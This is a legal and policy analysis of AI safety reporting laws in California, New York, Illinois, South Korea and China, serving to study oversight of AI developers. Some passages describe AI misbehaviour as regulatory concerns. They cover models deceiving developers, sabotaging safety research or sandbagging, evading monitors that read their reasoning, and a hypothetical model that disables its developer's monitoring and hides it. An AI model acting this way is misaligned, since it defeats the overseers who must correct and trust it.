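The report can be very brief. OES's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use. Developers and members of the public file through the same portal, which OES links from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

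A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report. It does not have to identify the root cause or send a final account, both of which the EU's code requires, and the Act gives OES no power to demand them. If the short statement lacks detail, OES can ask for more, but the developer can refuse.

OES could also stop receiving some of these reports. It may designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to or stricter than California's, and developers can then choose to comply with that rule instead, even if it doesn't require them to report anything to the state.

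### Summaries of the risk from internal use

Large developers must also send OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. This duty has received less attention than incident reporting, but it may well produce more information.

The Act requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. The Act addresses this weakness indirectly by requiring the company's published framework to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company must then follow the framework, so the number and depth of its assessments depend largely on what the company chose to promise.

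OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies the company's risk process to released models, but only "in some cases" to models in internal use, and then for the risk that a model gets around oversight. This is narrower than SB 53, which treats getting around oversight as only one example of a risk from internal use. An employee who used an unreleased model to plan a biological attack would be a danger even if the model did exactly as he asked. OpenAI may assess that danger too, but the framework's wording doesn't clearly commit it to doing so.

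The Act doesn't define "internal use", as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) points out. The article suggests that the phrase may refer to updates or modifications of a model. This seems too narrow, since the Act also requires the framework to cover decisions to use a model "extensively internally", which would be an odd way to describe an update. Whether testing counts as use is less clear. A company whose engineers write most of their code with an unreleased model is plainly using it, but one that has only run evaluations on the model could argue that it hasn't started using it.

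A developer that doesn't want to file every three months can choose "another reasonable schedule" and tell OES in writing. The Act doesn't require OES to approve the schedule. If the company in the hypothetical uplift trial, which finished on 10 April, had filed on 1 April under a six-month schedule, it could wait until 1 October to send its next summary. The state would learn of the result almost 25 weeks after the company did.

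#### Who may read the summaries

OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know and protect them from anyone else. An earlier version of the bill would have made the underlying assessments public, but the September 2025 amendments replaced this with confidential summaries.

The restrictions may keep the summaries from other officials. The Act expressly allows OES and the Attorney General to share incident reports and employees' reports, but not the summaries, with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The Attorney General enforces the duty to file the summaries, but the Act doesn't expressly allow that office to read them, so OES would presumably have to decide that the office's lawyers need to know. An OES official who finds something alarming in a summary has no express authority to send it to federal experts on biological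 weapons.

From 1 January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. Neither annual report has to cover the summaries, so legislators may not learn how many OES received or whether the risks described in them are growing. They may not learn much from the incident report either, because most events that would worry a government don't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

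### False and misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The wording isn't limited to official documents, so it could cover a blog post or an interview as well as a letter to OES. But a false denial that an agent had broken into a small firm's server would violate the Act only if it also misled people about catastrophic risk or the framework.

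The ban exempts a statement that the company made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances"; both conditions must hold. Suppose a company announces that its model gives novices no real help with biological weapons. If careful tests support the claim, the exception protects the company even if a better test later proves it wrong. If the company ran no tests, its sincere belief might not be enough, because the claim must also be reasonable. If its tests had shown the opposite, it could hardly claim good faith.

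Legislators added the exception in response to the bill's opponents. Some protection of this kind is sensible, since developers often have to make uncertain judgments about their models and would probably publish less if they risked a penalty for every honest mistake. But the exception also makes cases harder to prove, because the Attorney General would need to know what the company's staff believed and what evidence they had, and most of that information is inside the company.

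The ban on misleading statements doesn't punish a company for saying nothing, so a developer takes less risk under it by publishing no test results than by publishing only the favorable ones. If a developer publishes five reassuring biology tests and leaves out an alarming sixth, each published result may be accurate while the publication as a whole is misleading.

The Act limits this option by requiring large developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. Unlike signatories to the EU's code, however, developers have no express duty to correct the report after publishing it. If the uplift trial in April contradicts the announcement in March, the company can leave the announcement on its website,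 though a court might consider it misleading to keep repeating the claim.

Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. The Act doesn't require them to show the original to OES.

A large developer that breaks any of these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the Attorney General or a federal authority without retaliation. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

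### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it writes for itself. In 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, twice accused OpenAI of failing to do so.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which classifies models by the danger they pose. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

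OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its internal experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and said it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

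The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the newer model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's interpretation may be what the framework's drafters intended, but it deserves some suspicion because the company published it alongside the model whose compliance depended on it. The Act gives no guidance on interpreting an ambiguous framework, and no official approves frameworks in advance.

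OpenAI could also have changed the rule openly. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could relax a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new framework and its justification on 31 March, so the model would be available for four weeks before the public could see the safety rules that applied to it.

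#### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under SB 53, which changed which of the company's promises are legally binding. OpenAI keeps the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A failure like the one the Midas Project alleged in February may therefore no longer violate the duty to comply with the SB 53 framework, but a false claim about the Preparedness Framework could still be a misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

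The new framework describes four risk categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines tiers one to three for most of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI then assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The group was most concerned about loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess as a category.

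OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and pointed to its system cards and frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. Under the older framework, it had given Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "critical".

The new framework helps OpenAI more than Forlini's summary suggests. It commits the company to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation and describes most loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The company promises to record its results in a model report and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere, but it doesn't plainly promise to publish a tier for every model.

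The Midas Project has a stronger argument from the statute. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize, in their transparency reports, the assessments they carried out under their frameworks and the results. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI made this estimate for Astra, it had to publish a summary of the result, and it may have broken its own framework if it made no estimate.

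OpenAI could reply that it published the substance of a loss-of-control assessment under another heading. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The section covers honeypot tests, signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, and the limitations of monitoring. On 9 September the company added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. This is much of what a loss-of-control assessment would contain, and the Act doesn't require any particular heading.

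A published tier would still have added useful information. A model reaches tier two for loss of control if it performs like a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A government would want to know whether OpenAI thinks Astra can do both. Readers can roughly infer the tier for cyber offense from the "critical" rating, but the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating for loss of control.

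The allegation about the GPT-5.6 preview looks weakest. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but the Act's definition of deployment excludes giving outsiders access primarily to evaluate the model. OpenAI had limited the preview to trusted partners so that the model's capabilities could be assessed, and could argue that this was not a deployment.

If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It sued OpenAI in November, alleging public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

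Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to" developers "to choose what the rules are". This gives them a reason to write cautiously. OpenAI's framework, for instance, states that the company "may" seek input from external experts, a commitment it can hardly violate. A competitor that promised outside testing of every model would be safer to deal with but would run a greater legal risk. Developers have some reasons to be specific, such as their reputation and the EU code's more detailed requirements, which OpenAI's document is also meant to satisfy.

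### Implementation after the first year

The dispute also shows that outsiders have to rely on published documents to check compliance. The Midas Project compared a published framework with published system cards, which it could not have done with the confidential summaries. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, had warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

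Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (November 2026) give a more hopeful account in *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before governments commit to stricter rules. They argue that regulating too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify their claims. One writer has since moved to OES and another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

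The "trust" half of this description fits the statute better than the "verify" half. OES reviews what companies send, and the Attorney General can sue, but the Act gives neither the power to test a model or demand the data behind a summary. The state has begun to address this with a separate law, SB 813. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes it as a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI models for safety and risk.

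The Carnegie study found that California still has basic choices to make about implementation, including which companies the rules should cover. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. The Legislature would then decide whether to make any changes.

Another choice is how detailed the frameworks should be. The Act lists the topics that a framework must address but sets no minimum level of detail. The OpenAI dispute suggests that the level of detail will determine whether the duty to comply has much effect, since nobody can enforce a company's promise to act only "where appropriate".

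California must also decide how to triage incident reports. OES could receive a vague tip from a member of the public and a carefully worded report from a developer, and someone with technical knowledge would have to recognize that both describe the same event. The study predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more consequential as models improve, so the office will probably have to match reports like these more often.

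Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. They want the state to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Better forms and more expert staff at OES would help with the incidents that companies already have to report. But OES can't add a theft of weights or a narrowly avoided cyberattack to the four categories. Expanding the categories, as the governor's advisers proposed in November, would take a new law.

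## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed a broader definition of a reportable incident than California's, then replaced it before it took effect. The June 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Under that wording, a company might have had to report a theft of model weights even if it had not yet injured anyone.

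Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025. The law firm Davis Polk explains that her approval depended on lawmakers passing agreed amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. These replaced much of the text with language from California's law, though MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that several original provisions survived. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as most of Illinois's SB 315, which borrows heavily from the New York and California laws.

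### What the amendment changed

The original Act applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The amended Act uses California's computing and revenue thresholds instead. A distilled model now apparently counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

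Most of the other changes weakened the Act. The original penalty figures come from *Guide to the RAISE Act*, which describes the bill as it stood before the governor signed it.

| | June 2025 text | Amended text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of the worst harms | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Incidents that only increase the risk of such harm | Reportable | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer |
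| Testing for "unreasonable risk" before release | Required | Not required |
| Unredacted safety documents | Available to state officials | Kept by the company for five years |
| Misleading omissions | Prohibited if the company knew | Not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the original text, a company that published five reassuring biology tests and knowingly left out an alarming sixth could have broken the law by the omission alone. Under the amended Act, the Attorney General would have to show that what the company did publish was misleading. However, the amended Act no longer requires that the company acted knowingly, though it includes California's good-faith exception.

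The amendment also adopted California's requirements for transparency reports and summaries of the risk from internal use, and it created a state office to receive the summaries and incident reports. New York's law is probably stricter than California's in one respect, because a company's framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic on the statutory list, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. OpenAI's statement that it "may" seek input from external experts would be hard to defend as a detailed description.

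### The 72-hour clock

A frontier developer in New York has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a term that covers the same four kinds of event as in California. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that contains the amended text, the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

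These can be days apart. The second depends on what the company knows, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion, so it can't move the deadline by postponing its decision.

However, the Act joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't say that the earlier one applies. A company that missed the first deadline could argue that it had met the second. That argument looks weak, because a company normally has a reasonable belief by the time it makes a determination, so accepting the argument would leave the reasonable-belief clause with almost no effect. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies not to assume that they can always wait for final confirmation. The governor's December 2025 announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, mentioned only the 72 hours after "determining" that an incident occurred, so a company relying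 on it alone could easily overlook the earlier starting point.

New York also has California's 24-hour rule for incidents that could soon kill or seriously injure someone, and it likewise applies only if a critical safety incident has already occurred. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the 24-hour notice does not replace New York's 72-hour report to the state. California's law leaves open whether the notice replaces its own incident report.

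The report contains the same four items as California's, and amending it later is again optional. Three days will often be too short to find out why a model misbehaved, so a first report may contain little more than the fact that something happened.

### The office in the Department of Financial Services

Reports under New York's law go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

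DIGIT has to run two reporting channels. One takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. The other is confidential and takes large developers' summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review reports that the department's current guidance makes these summaries due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. A developer can request another reasonable schedule, but it takes effect only if DIGIT agrees, whereas in California it doesn't need OES's agreement.

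The company that finished its uplift trial on 10 April would have to file its second-quarter summary by 30 July, almost 16 weeks after the trial. This is later than the 1 July filing in the original example, but the company couldn't delay the summary until October without DIGIT's consent.

DIGIT can also share summaries more widely. It may send both summaries and incident reports to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. If a summary describes a model that can design pathogens, DIGIT can forward it to federal experts on biological weapons. Summaries and incident reports are both exempt from public records requests.

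#### Disclosure statements and fees

A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, three contacts and major owners, but contains no safety findings. For a private company, major owners are those with a stake of at least 5 percent. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes.

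DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which developers accept that the law covers them. The same companies pay the office's costs in "pro rata shares", but the Act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else.

#### Rulemaking

DIGIT can write rules to implement the Act and may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include requiring companies to report information from after a critical safety incident and to send their frameworks to the office. DIGIT could presumably use this power to require a root-cause analysis, or a final report like the one in the EU's code.

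It is less clear whether DIGIT could also require reports of near misses or alarming test results. The list of examples isn't exhaustive, so the text could allow such a rule. A company would object that lawmakers removed a broader trigger from the original Act, and that an office can't restore by regulation what the legislature took out. It would also point to the phrase "may consider", an odd way to grant a power to impose duties. Still, New York could try to require these reports without passing a new law, and neither California's nor Illinois's law contains a similar clause.

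#### Annual reports and federal substitutes

From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders. The report covers incidents in anonymized and aggregated form, recommended changes to the Act, and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The last item would let DIGIT describe trends in the confidential summaries, as long as doing so doesn't compromise trade secrets or security.

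DIGIT may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of New York's, if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Under a similar provision in California, a developer might report nothing to the state. New York requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report at the same time as it goes to federal authorities. The state would therefore still learn of the incident, though its own deadline would no longer apply.

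### Penalties and preparations in New York

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply if the company fails to report an incident, fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, or fails to follow its own framework. A company that skipped all four quarterly summaries in a year could owe up to $10 million, compared with $4 million in California. As in California, these penalties don't apply to smaller frontier developers.

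After notice and a hearing, DIGIT itself can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that operates without a disclosure statement. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, which is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Unwelcome publicity might be a stronger incentive to register.

The Act has no section on whistleblowers, unlike the laws of California and Illinois. An employee who knows that the company has failed to report an incident would have to rely on other laws for protection against retaliation.

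At the start of December 2026, New York's portal is open and its office is still hiring. Large developers have been able to register since 10 November and must do so by 1 January. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may take enforcement action against companies that don't register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

Marc Gilman joined DIGIT in September as its first full-time employee and deputy director for the RAISE Act. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that he came from Theta Lake, a compliance company, and that the state's budget for implementing the Act is $10.4 million. The state had not said how large the office would eventually be. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, department staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the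 Act, and more full-time hires would follow.

A new research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The center could give New York some of the technical expertise that California lacks, although the Act doesn't require developers to give it access to unreleased models. On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit for enforcement.

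Hochul has said she wants to build on the Act. In September, she raised one possible addition, a "kill switch" requirement, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

### Incident reports in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a law of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It has the same thresholds and four kinds of critical safety incident as the other two laws.

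Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but the period always starts when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't claim that the period began when it finished investigating. The report goes to both the Attorney General, who enforces the law, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as New York's.

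Large developers must also send the emergency agency summaries of their assessments of internal use, every three months or on another schedule that the agency accepts. Illinois is more restrictive than New York about sharing these summaries. The Act expressly allows officials to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it does not expressly allow them to share the summaries.

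A federal rule could displace more of the Illinois law than of New York's. To the extent that a developer complies with a federal rule Illinois has designated, it can satisfy the whole Illinois Act, not just the duty to report incidents, and it doesn't have to send the state copies. However, Illinois can designate a federal rule only if the rule requires independent audits.

### One incident under three clocks

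At 10 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer finds log entries suggesting that a model switched off part of its developer's monitoring and hid what it had done. The developer investigates and, at 4 p.m. on Thursday, confirms that the model deceived it in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deadlines depend on how much the company knew on Monday.

| State | If Monday's facts support a reasonable belief | If only Thursday's facts do |
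| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | Thursday 4 March, 10 a.m. | Sunday 7 March, 4 p.m. |
| New York | Thursday 4 March, 10 a.m. | Sunday 7 March, 4 p.m. |
| California | Tuesday 16 March | Friday 19 March |

Other state rules on weekend deadlines may move the Sunday deadlines to Monday. In the first column, the Illinois deadline passes six hours before the company finishes its investigation, so a company that waits for certainty breaks the law. It would also break New York's law on the better reading, but it could argue that Thursday's determination gave it until Sunday. California counts from discovery, which its law doesn't define. The table assumes that a company discovers an incident when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief, though a developer could argue for 19 March in either case.

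In all three states, if Monday's logs also show an imminent risk to someone's life, the company must alert an appropriate authority by 10 a.m. on Tuesday.

A developer subject to all three laws will probably find it simplest to write one report and send it to all three states by the earliest deadline. If so, California would receive the report on 4 March, up to 15 days before its own law requires. The New York and Illinois laws may improve California's reporting more than California could by just shortening its own deadline.

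The reasonable-belief standard also makes it easier to prove that a report was late. The Attorney General can compare the filing date with the dates on the company's logs and messages and ask what a reasonable company would have believed on Monday. But a shorter deadline doesn't make more events reportable, so the incident in which the agent almost got into the hospital's network would be no more reportable in New York or Illinois than in California.

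### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The duty to publish a safety framework also begins in 2028.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. But the state doesn't license auditors or approve the developer's choice, and the auditor still has an incentive to please a client who might hire it again next year.

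#### What the auditor examines

The auditor examines compliance, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. If a company's framework promises an uplift trial before each release, the auditor should check that the trial took place. If the framework only promises to run such trials "where appropriate", the auditor has much less to check.

The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which includes the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use and the ban on false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so on a literal reading the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident. The auditor would still review part of the process, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

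Legislators may have intended the audits to cover incident reporting too. A federal rule can substitute for the Illinois law only if it requires audits of "critical safety incident reporting" that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. That condition makes little sense if the state's audits don't cover incident reporting. Developers and auditors would do well to settle the question with the Attorney General before 2028, because an audit that checked incident reports could reveal failures that regulators would not otherwise discover.

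The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect security or trade secrets, the company can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality. The auditor writes a report on whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the quality of its internal controls.

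#### What the state receives

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the company may keep its redactions on much the same grounds as in California.

The Act does not require the company to give the state an unredacted audit report. Legislators evidently still expected officials to obtain one occasionally, because the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests. The company must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, which would at least preserve the evidence for a lawsuit.

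A company that fails to have the audit done faces the same maximum penalties as one that doesn't report an incident. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts these at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports might not arrive until well after January 2028. An auditor could read the full results of the April uplift trial at the company's offices, and the state could still receive a report with those results blacked out.

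## South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act goes further than the Illinois audits because it requires developers of covered models to submit the results of their safety work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Chinese government receives documents earlier, before a chatbot is released to the public, but they mostly concern what the chatbot says.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the Act's duties for frontier AI a world first. However, the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had begun the previous August.

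Article 32 requires a developer to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*, legislators had in mind the possibility that highly advanced AI could become uncontrollable. Weapons uplift should also count as a risk, because a draft ministry notice on Article 32 defines risk as possible harm to people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

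The Act also applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* explains that companies without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative if they have enough users or revenue there.

#### Whether any model is covered

In its comments on the draft notice, BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, lists three conditions a model must meet. It must have been trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California. It must also use the most advanced AI technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and basic rights.

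Two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, told reporters that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria. ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐* (2026) quotes him describing the safety duty as a precaution against future systems. Kyunghyang Shinmun also reported the government's position that no model in the world reaches the standard.

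If that was a claim about computing power, it was probably wrong. Researchers had estimated that two public models were above 10^26 operations in April 2025, and the research group Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 3 at about 4.6 × 10^26. The ministry's answer makes sense only if the other two conditions excluded every such model, which is hard to reconcile with what developers have since said about their own products. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cybersecurity danger. If Astra's training passed 10^26 operations, which seems likely, the model would appear to meet all three conditions.

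So some current models very probably pass the computing threshold, but in January the ministry recognized none as covered. The ministry has a lot of control over which models are covered. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree applied the duty only to models that also met criteria the minister announced.

The draft notice could also cover companies that never trained a large model from scratch. A company that substantially modifies a model, making it a covered one, takes on every duty in Article 32, and fine-tuning counts toward the computing total. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 10^25 more, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. If the model also meets the other conditions, the second company must assess risks over the model's whole life, including the original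 training, in which it had no part. The first company, which knows far more about the model, has no duty under Article 32.

BSA wants the second company to be responsible only for the risks created by its own changes. This seems fair to that company, but on its own it would leave nobody responsible for assessing the original training. The draft also lets companies exclude computing that didn't materially contribute to performance, but it doesn't define a material contribution, so a company just above the threshold could use the exception to get below it.

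#### When the results are due

The Act leaves the method of compliance to a notice from the ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* summarizes the timetable in the first draft of that notice, published in September 2025. A company would submit its results within three months of confirmation, presumably that its model is covered, and every year after that. It would also report within one month of a material change or a new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident.

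The one-month rule is the most valuable part because a test result can reveal a new risk without an accident. None of the three American laws has a similar trigger.

By August 2026 the ministry had a draft with a different timetable for incidents:

1. The company reports the incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.
2. It reports its initial response within seven days of the first report.
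3. It reports the outcome within 15 days of the first report, including the cause, the extent of the damage, the steps it took to remove any remaining risk, and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

A company that became aware of an incident on 1 March and reported it 24 hours later would have 15 days, until 17 March, to explain the cause. The EU's code allows 60 days from the incident's resolution. BSA objects that 15 days may be too short to find a root cause and that the work could distract engineers from making the system safe. The objection is reasonable for complicated failures, but BSA's alternative, a final report "as soon as practicable", would not make a slow company report sooner. A provisional report at 15 days and a corrected one later would avoid both problems.

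BSA's stronger complaint is that the definition of a reportable incident is too broad. An incident is reportable if a failure or similar problem in the AI causes a risk to materialize or seriously harms public safety. "Risk" includes harm to basic rights, which under South Korea's constitution include privacy, reputation, property and the choice of occupation, so a chatbot's defamatory answer might qualify. BSA warns that companies would report trivial errors, and that some might assess fewer risks so that fewer could materialize. It proposes limiting reports to deaths, serious injuries and major property damage. But that would also exclude the incidents California makes reportable in which a model deceives its developer.

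The draft doesn't specify whether the 24 hours start when a company suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred, or confirms it. BSA proposes starting them at confirmation, which would lose the advantage of Illinois's reasonable-belief standard.

The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026. BSA asked the ministry to wait until an expert study group, which was set up in March and includes BSA, had finished reviewing the Act. Legislators are also proposing changes. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, so officials could cover a model that doesn't meet the present criteria. Another would make companies set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks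 of connecting it to outside systems.

#### Penalties and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. It applies when a company disobeys a corrective order, according to *‘AI 워터마크’ 사업자에만 의무… 과태료 처분 1년 이상 유예* (민, 곽 and 조, 2026). A developer that withheld its results would therefore have a chance to hand them over before risking a fine. California can seek a penalty without such an order.

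The ministry has announced a grace period for this penalty that will last at least one year, until 22 January 2027 or later. ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026) reports that during this period the ministry will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or grave violations of human rights. The duties still apply because the ministry rejected calls to suspend them (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

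It isn't publicly known whether any developer has submitted results under Article 32. If the ministry still thinks no model is covered, it may not have asked for results.

### China's assessment and filing for generative AI

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, applies this description to generative AI services open to the public. The article doesn't expressly require companies to finish the process before launch, but in practice the CAC expects them to.

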